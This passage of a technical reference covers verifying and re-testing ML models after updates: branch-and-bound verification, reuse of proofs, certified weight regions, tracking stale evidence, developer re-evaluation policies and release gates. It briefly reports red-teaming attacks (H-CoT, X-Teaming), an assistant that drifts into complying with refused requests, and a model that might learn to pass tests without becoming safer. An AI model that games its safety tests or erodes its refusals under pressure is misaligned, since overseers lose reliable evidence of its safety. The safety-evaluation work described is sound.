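The lower bound is positive on both halves, which proves the property for the whole range. In this procedure, called *branch and bound*, the verifier keeps splitting until it has proved every part or found a *counterexample*, an input that breaks the property. Many verifiers split according to whether a neuron is on or off, as the split at 0.5 does, because b switches on there. With n neurons there can be 2ⁿ combinations of on and off states, so the choice of splits largely determines how long a proof takes. A *complete* verifier always reaches an answer given enough time, while an incomplete one is usually faster but may fail to prove a true property.

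### Retraining on counterexamples

The most direct way to use a verifier is to check the network during training and retrain it when the check fails. *Systems and Methods for Safety-Aware Training of AI-Based Control Systems* (Kapinski, Deshmukh and Prokhorov, 2020), a patent application from Toyota and the University of Southern California, describes this method for networks that control vehicles. At each training iteration, a solver checks whether the current weights satisfy a safety constraint. If they don't, the solver produces counterexamples, and the network trains again with a cost function that penalises unsafe states. This repeats until the solver proves that the weights satisfy the constraint.

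Any network this loop produces satisfies the constraint, but the loop is not guaranteed to end. It can also be slow. If a proof takes ten seconds and training takes 100,000 steps, checking every step adds more than eleven days. Most teams could check only the finished candidate or a few checkpoints.

Retraining may not remove a counterexample, and it can create others. *Towards a study of performance for safe neural network training* (Kheterpal and Jeannin, 2023) points out that training never guarantees the right answer on every training example, so adding a counterexample to the data does not ensure that the network will handle it correctly. Suppose a version of the small detector has the output y = a − 3b + 0.5. At noon y is −0.5, and the detector misses the pedestrian. The team adds noon images and retrains, which gives y = 2a − 3b − 0.1. The output at noon is now 0.9, but at dusk it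 has fallen from 0.5 to −0.1, so the detector now misses the pedestrian at dusk. Other training images, without pedestrians, may have lowered the constant. The team therefore has to verify the whole property again after each repair, and it should keep old counterexamples in the safety suite as a quick first check.

Kheterpal and Jeannin propose to compare three ways of keeping training safe. Their test case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, where small networks can replace the original lookup table of 120 million states. The first method adds a penalty to the loss that grows with the distance between the network's behaviour and a verified safe region. The second allows unsafe behaviour for a set number of iterations, then returns to the last safe weights if the network is still unsafe. The third uses the verifier's intermediate results to adjust the weights of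 the last hidden layer until all outputs fall in the safe range.

Only the last of these aims to make the network correct by construction. The penalty is a heuristic, and returning to safe weights could leave a team with the same network after every attempt. Kheterpal and Jeannin's main concern is that training may have to pass through unsafe weights to reach a good solution, in which case a strict constraint would keep it near the start. They had no results when they published the proposal.

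### Reusing the last proof

When a candidate closely resembles the reference version, the verifier can reuse part of the earlier proof instead of starting from scratch. Suppose retraining changes the second neuron of the original detector to b = max(0, 2.1x − 1). The verifier can start with the two halves of the range that worked last time, which skips the failed attempt on the whole range. It still has to recalculate the bounds, because the old bound of 0.5 is no longer correct. The lowest possible y is now 0.45 in the first half and 0.4 in the second, so the property still holds.

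Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues built a tool called IVAN that works this way (*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, 2023). It records the tree of splits from the first proof, removes those that helped little and favours the kinds that worked well. They tested it on image classifiers with up to 9,508 neurons after *quantisation*, which stores each weight with fewer digits to reduce the computation needed to run the network. Verification was 1.9 to 4.4 times as fast as starting from scratch after 16-bit quantisation, and 1.3 to 2.0 times as fast after 8-bit quantisation. The gains came mainly from difficult properties. One proof that had taken 75.5 seconds took 1.7, while easy proofs became slightly slower.

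The advantage disappears when the weights change more. Ugare and colleagues altered every weight at random by 2%, 5% or 10%. At 2%, IVAN was still faster on all five classifiers, by a factor of 1.3 to 2.0. At 10%, it was slower than starting from scratch on four of them. They consider even the 2% change larger overall than typical quantisation or fine-tuning, so the method may suit a lightly fine-tuned candidate. It would probably not suit one trained from new random weights, even with the same architecture, because a given neuron may then have an entirely different role, which would make the old splits arbitrary.

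An outdated proof slows IVAN down but cannot lead it to a false proof, because IVAN still checks every part of the input range on the new network. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) applies the same principle to failures. If the old network had a counterexample, the method first searches for one in the same part of the tree, a quick way to check whether a repair has worked.

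A team can also reuse a proof from an intermediate layer of the network. FANC, from Ugare, Singh and Misailovic's *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (2022), looks for a *template*, a range of values at that layer from which the remaining layers always produce the right answer. For a new version of the network, FANC adjusts the template and runs the verifier only as far as that layer. If all the possible values there fall inside the template, the proof is complete. The median speedup was 1.55 times for quantised networks and 1.48 times for *pruned* ones, which have had some of their weights removed, and the largest was 4.1 times. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* reports the same maximum for a related method that reuses statistical certificates instead of proofs.

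*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) studies templates shared between many similar questions and finds that careless reuse can make verification slower. Its tool, FastCert, chooses the layers automatically and uses no templates if they are unlikely to help. FastCert was 1.3 times as fast on average as an existing template method. On one network that recognises handwritten digits, the existing templates covered 28.7% of the cases and saved almost no time, while FastCert's covered 92.0% and made verification 1.4 times as fast. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) also speeds up a series of related questions, by storing combinations of neuron states that the verifier has already ruled out. These savings help when a single candidate has to pass many checks, even if its weights have changed too much for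 the old proof to be useful.

For changes to the last layer, Ugare and colleagues also calculated how far the weights can move before the old splits might stop working. In the original two-neuron detector, the lowest bound on y is 0.5. The outputs of the two neurons are at most 2 and 1, so the list (a, b) has a length of at most √(2² + 1²), or about 2.24. If retraining changes the two output weights by a combined distance d, y falls by at most 2.24 × d. The property therefore survives any change with

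d ≤ 0.5 / 2.24 ≈ 0.22

A team could accept every such update without running the verifier again.

### Certifying a region of weights in advance

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, extend this idea to all the weights that a team wants to train. They call an update method *δ-safe* if, whatever new data it receives,

expected error of the updated network on the old task ≤ δ

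The error can be any suitable score where lower is better, and the researchers use one minus the accuracy. If the current network meets the limit, leaving it unchanged is δ-safe, so the definition does not require the network to learn anything new.

A *locally invariant domain* is a connected region of weight settings that contains the current setting and in which every setting meets the limit. A training method that always keeps the weights inside such a region is δ-safe, even if someone chose the new data to do harm.

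Suppose a detector has a single weight, w, currently 3. It reports a pedestrian if w × x is at least 1, where x measures how much the image resembles a pedestrian. The team has four test images and allows one error, so δ is 25%.

| x | Right answer | The detector is right if |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Pedestrian | w is at least 2 |
| 0.4 | Pedestrian | w is at least 2.5 |
| 0.25 | No pedestrian | w is below 4 |
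| 0.2 | No pedestrian | w is below 5 |

Any w from 2 to just under 5 causes at most one error, so this is the largest safe region. Interval bound propagation cannot certify all of it because it considers each image separately. The second image could be wrong (if w is 2.2) and so could the third (if w is 4.5), so the method counts two errors, although no single weight causes both. It can certify the range from 2 to just under 4, or from 2.5 to just under 5.

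In a real network, each trainable weight has its own interval. The calculation is the same as for the brightness detector, except that the weights vary and the input stays fixed. It takes at most about four times as long as running the network normally.

To find a large region, the researchers maximise

size of the region + λ × (δ − worst-case error in the region)

The search alternates between *primal* steps, which adjust the ends of the intervals to increase the total, and *dual* steps, which adjust λ, the weight of the penalty for breaking the limit. A dual step raises λ while the worst-case error is above δ and lowers it while the error is below δ. If the search widens the interval by moving its lower end from 2.5 to 2.4, the worst-case error jumps to 50%, and λ rises until the penalty outweighs the gain in the total and the search shrinks the interval again.

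The search uses the probability that the network assigns to the right answer, because this changes smoothly. The number of errors changes in jumps, so it gives the search no slope to follow. A separate check then calculates the worst-case accuracy of the finished region. A poor search can produce a region that is too small, but this check prevents a false certificate for the test examples.

During the next training run, the team *projects* every update into the region by moving any weight outside its interval to the nearest end. If the interval is 2.5 to 4.9, a weight of 6 becomes 4.9 and a weight of 3.5 stays the same. Projection works with any training procedure because it uses only the weights that the procedure produces.

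With several tasks, the network's weights have to stay where all the regions overlap. Suppose w is now 4.9, and the team finds that its night images allow any weight from 4 to 7. From then on, w has to stay between 4 and 4.9. Each new task can only narrow the overlap, but if the team has kept data from the old tasks, it can calculate a new region for all of them around the current weights.

The pedestrian team should treat daylight, dusk and wheelchair users as separate tasks, each with its own limit, so that a good average cannot hide a failure in one of them.

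### Regions too small to learn in

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on a small network that learned to recognise handwritten digits, two at a time. In the hardest version, the network had to distinguish all the digits it had seen so far. When the researchers kept it inside a region calculated from the first task alone, the certificate was valid, but the network had little room to learn and its accuracy on the second task was only 20%.

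The region can be large and still leave the wrong weights free. During the search, the intervals kept growing for weights that had little influence on the output, while the regions most useful for the second task appeared early, so the researchers saved several regions along the way. They also tried using a sample of data from the next task to decide which weights to leave free. With the sample and 82.5% of the weights frozen, accuracy on the second task averaged 73%, although it varied widely between runs. Without a sample, the best average was 39%. The hospital could supply a sample because it knows roughly what next week's conversations will look like, but a team preparing for an unexpected change could not.

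Training on two tasks took 43 seconds with the method, including 13 seconds to calculate the region, and 16 seconds with ordinary training. The depth of the network matters more than the extra time, because interval bounds become looser with every layer. As a result, the early layers get very narrow intervals and are effectively frozen.

In the experiments with larger models, the researchers updated only the end of the network. They converted texts into embeddings with models from five companies and trained a single layer on those embeddings to recognise hate speech. They then certified a region for that layer and updated the layer within that region on five other datasets. The certificates guaranteed useful accuracy on the original data. Accuracy on the new data was sometimes as good as without the constraint and sometimes slightly lower. Similar experiments extended a classifier of English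 reviews to other languages. The embedding models never changed, so the results do not show that anyone can certify an update to a whole language model.

The certificate also rests on a sample of test data. The definition of a δ-safe update concerns the expected error on all inputs of a given kind, which a team can only estimate. Using Hoeffding's inequality, the researchers require

worst-case error on the sample ≤ δ − √(ln(1/β) / (2N))

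where N is the number of examples and β is the accepted probability of a false certificate. With 1,000 examples and β = 5%, the last term is 3.9 percentage points. To guarantee that the detector misses at most 7% of pedestrians, the team therefore needs a worst-case rate of 3.1% or less across the whole region. For the hospital's limit of 0.5% on chest pain messages, the formula requires about 60,000 examples even if there are no errors. If no setting in the region fails on any example, the simpler rule for perfect scores also applies, and about 600 examples are enough.

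If the examples influenced the choice of region, the certificate will be too optimistic. A valid certificate covers every network in the region, so the team can make 52 weekly updates without collecting new labels for that property, whereas an ordinary test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. The team needs a new certificate if an update leaves the region or if the inputs change.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

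The best evidence on how large a network verifiers can handle comes from an annual competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, answered 3,108. Its developers built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

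The networks ranged from 100 weights to 138 million, but this range gives too favourable an impression. The largest, an image classifier, appeared in only 18 questions. Some image generators had up to 68 million weights, but only five of their inputs could vary. The *transformers* in the vision benchmark, which have the same basic design as language models, had at most 76,000 weights. A small language model with 8 billion weights is about 100,000 times as large as the largest of these transformers.

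Verification can be slow even for networks trained to be easier to verify. Kaulen tested six such image classifiers for the competition, allowing 1,000 seconds per question. Each question was whether the network would still classify a given image correctly if every pixel changed by up to a small amount. The verifier left 2,994 of the 60,000 questions unanswered, including 1,433 for one network. Running those 1,433 one after another would take more than 16 days of computing.

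That network was a wider version of another in the set. Widening raised the ordinary accuracy from 83.5% to 85.4% but lowered the share of images with a proof from 66.0% to 60.3%. The number of unanswered questions more than doubled, so the wider network may be just as robust but harder to verify. Even so, a team that chose it for its accuracy would have less evidence of safety.

Verifiers also contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once, NeuralSAT 94 times and Agate 955 times, partly because of a last-minute bug. False proofs are more serious than false counterexamples, which waste time, because a team that trusts a false proof can put an unsafe network into use. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but a running network rounds its results, so a proof with almost no margin may not hold for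 it. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, a team can run two independent verifiers and investigate any disagreement.

A faster verifier would still need a property that someone can write as a formula. ACAS Xu has five numerical inputs, so engineers can specify a range of aircraft positions and speeds and the advice that the network must give. Nobody can write a formula that describes every image containing a pedestrian. Verifiers of image networks start from particular photographs and prove that small changes to them do not change the network's output, but these proofs do not cover other photographs. For the hospital's model, the team would need a formula that captures "directs the patient to emergency care" in any wording.

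The hospital could more realistically verify a small filter in front of the model. One of the competition's benchmarks, safeNLP, includes a medical-query classifier with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. Its developers take a sentence, generate variations with the same meaning and convert them all into embeddings of 30 numbers. They draw the smallest box that contains these embeddings and use the verifier to try to prove that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. With this kind of filter, the hospital could recognise messages about chest pain and send a fixed reply about emergency care.

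The proof would cover only the filter, not the model that produces the embeddings, and a patient's own wording might fall outside all the boxes. If the hospital retrains the embedding model, its embeddings will change, and the team will have to redraw the boxes and rerun the verifier, even if the filter stays the same.

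## Fitting the checks into a development process

The hospital now has a working suite, a held-out set and a judge that needs regular checks, and it may also have a small filter to verify. Running everything on every checkpoint would take more of the doctors' time than the hospital can spare, but running it once a month could let several bad candidates reach patients. The team has to decide when to run each check and which earlier results it can still rely on after a change. Process models for aircraft, cars and medical devices mostly help with the timing, and several proposals from 2026 address the reuse of earlier results.

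### Where established processes place the check

Engineers often draw a development process as a V. The team works down the left arm from the requirements for the whole system to its parts, builds the parts, and works up the right arm by testing larger and larger assemblies. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software, turned the V into a W by adding steps for a trained network in the middle. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe the steps:

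1. The team sets the requirements for the system and the network.
2. It collects and labels data for training, validation and testing.
3. It chooses the metrics, the architectures to try and the rule for picking a model.
4. It trains and validates repeatedly until it has one best model.
5. It evaluates that model on the test set and passes the failures to the safety assessment.
6. It converts the model to run on the aircraft's hardware.
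7. It checks the converted model's speed and memory use, and whether it still performs as well as before.
8. An independent check covers whether the team used the data correctly and whether the data meets the requirements.
9. The team verifies the system against its original requirements.

Most retraining happens within step 4, which uses only validation data, so only one model reaches the test set. Cima and colleagues note that the wording of their first report was misleading on this point. A team may evaluate several models on the test set, but it must control this carefully or the results no longer support a guarantee about new data. If a model fails at step 5 and the team retrains it, the team will test the new model on the same data unless it replaces the test set.

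Step 7 catches changes that don't involve training. Different hardware or software can alter some of an unchanged network's results, so the network that passes at step 5 may not behave exactly like the one on the aircraft.

EASA and Daedalean worked through the process on two camera systems, one that guides landings and one that spots other aircraft, and they report successful trials on other aviation systems. These trials are good evidence that engineers can follow the process, but weaker evidence that it catches more faults than another process would.

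*AI-Blueprint for Deep Neural Networks* (Wozniak, Putzer and Cârlan, 2021) treats AI as a third kind of technology beside hardware and software, and gives it its own process model. Each phase of development has methods and metrics for building confidence in the system. A team that follows this approach would repeat the measurements for every phase that a change affects, not only the final test.

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, describes an iterative lifecycle. The team derives safety requirements for the AI component, prepares the data, trains and tests the network, and returns to an earlier step if the results fall short. The team continues to monitor the component after release. If cars on the road repeatedly failed to detect wheelchair users, the team would go back to its data requirements, retrain the pedestrian detector and evaluate it again.

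A manufacturer that makes a significant change to a medical device after approval normally has to submit a new application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). With a *predetermined change control plan*, the FDA reviews a limited set of future changes in advance, and the manufacturer can make them without applying again. In guidance first finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks for a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

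The maker of a network that looks for diabetic eye disease could, for example, plan to retrain it for new types of camera and set a minimum accuracy for each type. It would test every retrained version against these minimums and release only those that pass. Retraining the network to detect a second disease would fall outside the plan. The regulator in effect approves the tests before anyone knows the results, so the plan protects patients only from deterioration that the tests can detect.

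### Deciding which results have expired

A pipeline that rebuilds and tests software automatically can save time by reusing earlier results, provided it can identify which ones still apply. Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (AAAI 2026) proposes storing each safety result with its metric, its conditions and a *hash* of the component tested. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file that changes when the file does. After a change, the pipeline follows the links between components and rechecks only those that depend on the changed one.

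Zhao also proposes rules for calculating new results from old ones. In an illustrative example, a chatbot searches 8,000 documents that are 95% accurate, and the team adds 2,000 that are 80% accurate. The accuracy of the combined collection is

(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92

This works because the accuracy of a collection is an average over its documents, but the safety of networks does not combine so simply. Zhao's second example is a pair of classifiers that vote. Under attack, one is right on 80% of images and the other on 60%. Zhao suggests 60% as a conservative estimate for the pair. But if the classifiers fail on different images, both are right on only 40%, and the pair could be wrong on the other 60%. The team therefore has to test the pair together. Zhao built a prototype but presents the chatbot as an illustration, not as evidence that the rules work in general.

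Such records can also show when results are out of date. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) proposes a strict rule that a team may reuse a result only if it has a complete list of what the result depends on, such as the model, dataset and hardware, and nothing on the list has changed. *R-BED* (2026) proposes a register that also takes into account the size of the change and the importance of the component. If the change is minor, the team may only have to record it. For other changes, a person has to confirm that the result still holds, or the team has to repeat the test. Each result also has a review date, and some have a fixed expiry date. The strict rule is better for a network's weights, because the size of an update is a poor guide to its effect on safety.

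Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, apply the same idea to robots that learn from practice. They recommend recording which version of each component a check used, and marking the check as stale when any of those components changes. A single date for the whole robot would be too crude, because a new gripper, for instance, may invalidate a limit on grip force but not the strategy of letting go, backing away and trying again.

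An update can also make a safeguard ineffective without changing the safeguard itself. For example, if an update changes the scale on which a robot represents its movements, a limit written in the old scale may permit different movements. Luo and colleagues inferred their recommendations from failures in the studies they reviewed, and nobody has yet tested those recommendations over several generations of a robot.

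A test result can even become outdated between two stages of training. *Safin-1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, used a standard method to remove hazardous biological knowledge from a language model. The model's score on a multiple-choice test fell from 82.6% to 56.9%, where guessing would give 25%. After ordinary training on another 250 million tokens, the score was back at 81.7%. A team that tested the model only after the removal, before the further training, would have released a model with almost all of the original knowledge.

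### How often pipelines reuse outdated results

*Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (Mukhopadhyay and Nalla, 2026) measured how well developers track dependencies in public projects that use Data Version Control. This tool divides a pipeline into stages, such as preparing data, training and evaluation. Developers declare which files each stage depends on, and the tool reruns a stage only when a declared dependency changes. The researchers replayed 38,083 changes from 714 projects and analysed the code to see which files the stages used besides those declared.

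The table compares rules for deciding what to rerun. The last two columns give the share of changes after which the pipeline would have reused at least one outdated result. The software environment includes the versions of the libraries the code needs.

| Rule | Stages rerun | Outdated result reused (code and settings) | Same, including the software environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun everything | 100% | 0% | 0% |
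| Follow declared dependencies | 16.6% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| Also track imported code | 18.4% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Also track the environment | 26.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Rerun everything after an undeclared change | 54.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Automatically tracking imported code and the environment prevents most reuse of outdated results and still avoids nearly three quarters of the work. Without this tracking, 31% of the projects would have reused an outdated result at least once. In evaluation stages, 4.9% of reused results were out of date, compared with 2.8% in training and 2.0% in data preparation.

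Many of the missed changes were harmless. The researchers examined 40 cases by hand and found a real undeclared dependency in 36, but the change had plausibly affected the result in only 14. They estimate that about 1.2% of all changes led to the reuse of a result when a fresh run would have produced a different one. They also tried to rerun 40 cases, but only three ran successfully with consistent results, and the output had changed in one of those.

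One project estimates house values for property taxes in Cook County, Illinois. In January 2024, its developers corrected a line in the evaluation script that had set a maximum of 1 for certain estimates instead of a minimum of 1. Nobody had declared the script as a dependency, so the tool would have kept the old statistics. The replay found reuse of outdated results in 83 of the 264 changes made before the developers declared their scripts that August, and in none of the 141 changes made afterwards.

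A team can look for missing dependencies by rerunning a random sample of the checks whose results it would otherwise reuse. If it reruns 10% of them at each release, and each rerun would expose the problem, an undeclared dependency has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of going unnoticed for 20 releases. In the replay, however, rerunning 10% and declaring each dependency this exposed prevented at most 22% of outdated reuse, because developers kept adding new files. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla recommend treating a discrepancy as a sign that the whole dependency list is unreliable.

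For the hospital, the list should include the weights, the system prompt, the temperature, the reasoning limit, any documents the model searches, the hardware and software, the test prompts, and the judge with its instructions. In one case the researchers examined, the system prompt had been rewritten and nobody had declared the change. Every test of the model's behaviour depends on the weights, so all those results expire when the model is retrained. The hospital can therefore save time only on other checks, such as those of the training data.

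### What each kind of change invalidates

The following table is this reference's own synthesis of the evidence in the earlier sections. It is not part of any standard, and nobody has tested it as a rule to follow.

| Change | Results that expire | Results that can remain valid |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | All tests of behaviour, proofs about the old weights, checks of classifiers that read internal activity | Hazard analysis, checks of the training data, memory tests |
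| Training data | Everything that expires with a new seed, checks of the training data, and the judge's accuracy if the answers change in style | Hazard analysis, memory tests |
| Architecture | Everything that expires with a new seed, and tests of speed and memory | Hazard analysis, checks of the training data |
| Numerical precision | Tests of behaviour and proofs for the converted network, and tests of speed and memory | Hazard analysis, checks of the training data, results for the original network if it stays in use |
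| Reasoning setting | Tests of behaviour at the new setting, and checks of how much the written reasoning reveals | Hazard analysis, checks of the training data, results for settings that stay in use |

Kaplan found that a loss of safety may show up only with reasoning off. The reasoning setting is easy to overlook because changing it does not change the weights.

A proof can remain valid after retraining if it covers a region of weights that includes the new ones. Outdated results are still useful because the team needs the reference version's verdicts to identify newly failing cases.

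### A loop of attack, repair and testing

*Safin-1.5* makes the search for new failures part of the training cycle. Each round begins with automated red-teaming, in which programs attack the current model and keep the attacks that produce unsafe answers. The system then trains small pilot versions with different combinations of attacks and training methods. It gives the most promising combinations a full training run and tests every saved checkpoint as a possible update.

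An update has to reduce successful attacks without making the model much less helpful or worse at following instructions. Helpfulness and instruction following are compared with the initial model, so small losses cannot add up over many rounds. But once the model resists the original attacks well, the loop can switch to harder ones. It then accepts a small rise in the success of the original attacks compared with the current model, and these rises could add up over many rounds.

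The published results come from one round on the final architecture. The success rate of H-CoT, an attack that manipulates a model's reasoning, fell from 64% to 14%, while the rate on HarmBench rose from 1.00% to 1.25%. The model fully answered 86.8% of harmless requests, down from 95.2% before the round, and its instruction-following score fell from 92.6% to 87.1%. The paper mainly compares the new model with the older Safin-1, which answered 88.4% of harmless requests. This makes the drop of 8.4 percentage points from the model that entered the loop look like a drop of 1.6.

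The researchers used H-CoT to choose checkpoints, so it was not a held-out test, although they describe it as a test of attacks that the red-teaming programs do not use. They do not list X-Teaming, an attack that adapts over several turns of conversation, among the tests they used to choose checkpoints. X-Teaming succeeded 64.8% of the time against Safin-1 and 32.1% against Safin-1.5, though part of the improvement may come from the new architecture.

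A single fixed training method, applied to the same starting model, also reduced H-CoT's success rate to 14%, but the score for following instructions fell to 72.5%. For this model, the loop's main advantage was that it did less damage to usefulness. On Safin-1, the loop also protected the model better, with attacks succeeding 6% of the time, compared with 24% for the fixed method.

The loop trains the model with removable parts that hold hazardous knowledge, but tests it with those parts removed, because the public receives that version. The hospital should likewise test the model with the system prompt, filter and numerical precision it will have when patients use it.

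### A schedule for the hospital

In a practical schedule, the team runs a test less often the more resources it needs. Before training, the team can count how many of the week's questions the reference version refuses and search the training data for canary strings from the test files.

At each checkpoint, an automatic judge scores answers to 100 prompts that are not part of the full suite. Suppose 2% of the reference version's answers are unsafe and the alarm goes off at six or more unsafe answers. If the answers are independent and safety has not changed, about 1.5% of checkpoints will trigger a false alarm. The test detects a rise to 10% about 94% of the time, but a rise to 3% only about 8% of the time. A team can therefore use it to stop a badly damaged training run early, but a pass is weak evidence about the finished candidate's safety, partly because safety can deteriorate later in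 the run.

Each finished candidate goes through the full suite, which includes the 1,000 prompts, harmless questions, the held-out set and capability tests, all run at the temperature and reasoning settings that patients will get. The judge first relabels its fixed set of reference answers. Doctors then read the answers whose verdicts changed. In the earlier example, 20 verdicts changed, so a doctor would need about 20 minutes at one minute per answer.

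Before release, doctors and security specialists should spend a few days trying to provoke failures that the suite does not cover. A hospital that released every weekly candidate would need this expert test 52 times a year. If it kept training weekly but released monthly, it would need 12. An urgent correction could go out sooner, after the full suite and a shorter expert test of the affected topics. A new base model or architecture should always get the full expert test.

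For the pedestrian detector, the quick test could use a few hundred images, and the full suite could use all the recorded and simulated scenes, followed by driving on a test track. The team would repeat the full suite after converting the network to run on the car's computer, and run a verifier on any property that the team can write as a formula.

Testing should continue even if training stops. Patients may ask about a new medicine, or someone may publish a new attack, so the hospital should repeat the full test after such events and at least every few months.

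### How often frontier developers re-evaluate

The largest AI developers publish policies for managing severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that nine specify when or how often to run evaluations. The table gives examples as they stood in December 2025.

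| Developer | Regular interval | Other occasions |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | At least every six months | During and after pre-training, and before release |
| Naver | Every three months, as a goal | When performance has increased sixfold |
| Google DeepMind | No fixed interval | The first external release, and later versions with meaningful new capabilities or much better performance |
| OpenAI | No fixed interval | New frontier models, significant changes in how people can use a model, and updates with an unexpectedly large gain in capability |
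| Amazon | "Ongoing" | During training, before release, and before major updates that could increase capability |

Most of these triggers depend on a model's capabilities. Fine-tuning can make a model more willing to answer harmful requests without making it more capable, so a capability trigger may miss the safety drift that testing every cycle is meant to catch. Testing at fixed intervals is no substitute for this, because a team that trains weekly would produce 26 candidates between tests six months apart. Companies may test their updates far more often than their policies require.

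Anthropic's policy has changed since METR's comparison. The earlier version called for a comprehensive evaluation when a model became notably more capable, including after a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the February 2026 version commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months, covering all its publicly released models and internal ones that could pose significant additional risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July, the fifth version in under five months, so anyone relying on a particular commitment should check that it still applies.

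Government rules use a similar mix of dates and events. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers should run lighter tests at set points, which they can define by time, computing power or stage of development. They should do a full assessment before release, and again if there are reasonable grounds to think the case for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". That condition could apply when a model becomes less safe without becoming more capable. For their most capable models, developers also have to update their report at least every six months.

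California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. They must also send the state a summary of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. Under either set of rules, it matters a great deal who decides whether a modification is substantial or the earlier case still holds.

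### Models that keep learning after release

All of these schedules assume that the model stays fixed between updates. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers *continual learning*, in which a model's weights change while people are using it, so the version that was tested may no longer exist a month later.

The post gives the example of a programming assistant that learns from its users' reactions. When it refuses a request about a security weakness, some users explain that they are security professionals, and many of them are. The assistant gradually learns to comply when someone objects. The original test of its refusals then no longer reflects how it behaves, even though nobody has attacked it.

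The post suggests limiting how much a model may differ from its tested version before it needs a new evaluation. Limiting changes in its answers to a fixed set of prompts would be more useful than limiting changes in its weights, because the size of an update is a poor guide to its harm. The system also has to keep the test conversations out of its learning data, or it may learn to pass the test without becoming safer.

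Other suggestions are to log what the model learns, to separate the parts that learn from the parts responsible for safety, and to give regulators a continuous view of the model's behaviour. The post describes none of these as fully developed. Another hope in the post is that researchers will be able to check after each batch of updates whether the mechanisms behind refusals are still intact. Current measurements, such as the refusal direction, are not reliable enough for that.

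The hospital can avoid the problem by letting a separate copy learn while patients use a frozen one, and replacing the frozen copy only after the usual tests. But a correction that a doctor makes on Monday will then not reach patients until the next release.

A system with frozen weights can still become unsafe if it changes in other ways. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, surveyed research on agents (AI systems that act through tools), focusing on those that update their own memories, skills or procedures. They conclude that a team has to check safety both when the system stores something and when it later uses it, because harmless information can become dangerous in a new context. Suppose the hospital's model saves a note that a nurse on the intensive care ward may receive instructions for unusually high doses. The note is correct, but applying it to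 a patient at home could be fatal.

The Oxford post points out that stored documents are easier to correct than weights because people can delete them. Chen and colleagues' survey suggests that deletion may not be enough, since the system may already have copied a document's contents into a summary or a general rule. They found little research on repairing these copies, or on whether a repair lasts once the system resumes learning. If the hospital gives its model a memory, it should save a version of the memory with each candidate and run the suite with that memory loaded. After deleting a dangerous note, it should repeat the prompts that exposed the problem, immediately and again after the system has been in use for some time.

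## Deciding whether to accept, block or roll back a version

In the hospital's last comparison, the candidate gave 28 unsafe answers and the reference version gave 20, which was not enough evidence to tell whether safety had really declined. Someone still has to decide which version patients get. The *gate* is the rule for making this decision from the test results. A team should write its gate before seeing the results, because afterwards it can nearly always find a rule that lets a promising candidate through.

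### Writing the gate

The hospital could use the following gate, in which the figures are invented. The reference version is the first one that the doctors approved.

| Measure | Hard limit | Tolerated rise over the reference version | If the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain answers that omit emergency care | 0.5% | A doctor reads every newly failing case | Keep the old version |
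| Unsafe answers in the whole suite | 4% | 1 percentage point | Test once more on 1,000 new prompts, then decide |
| Harmless questions refused | 5% | 2 percentage points | Accept, and read a sample of refusals for a week |

Like SURE, this gate can accept a candidate, block it or send it for further investigation. The last column varies by row because a wrong decision about chest pain can kill someone, while a few extra refusals mostly annoy people. A second test gives a bad candidate another chance to pass, so the team should split its error allowance between the two tests.

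The gate also needs a rule for missing results. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly trains a language model with 4 billion weights. The system's gate counts any unmeasured check as failed. Otherwise a team in a hurry could pass a candidate by skipping a test the candidate was likely to fail.

An organisation that rents its model from a provider, such as a hospital, can still check each update before adopting it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends that such organisations write their own rules for the model's behaviour, with measurable thresholds, and adopt an update only if it meets them, regardless of the provider's benchmark scores.

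Finally, the gate's rules should specify who may override it. The hospital could let any doctor on the review panel block a candidate that has passed. Releasing one that has failed could require the medical director's signature, a written reason and a deadline for the team to fix the fault.

### What to do when the evidence is unclear

The candidate's unsafe rate rose by 0.8 percentage points, with a one-sided 95% margin of error of about 0.73 points in each direction. The hospital tolerates a rise of up to 1 point. Three similar-sounding rules lead to different decisions.

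| Rule | Calculation | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The measured rise is within the tolerance | 0.8 is below 1 | Accept |
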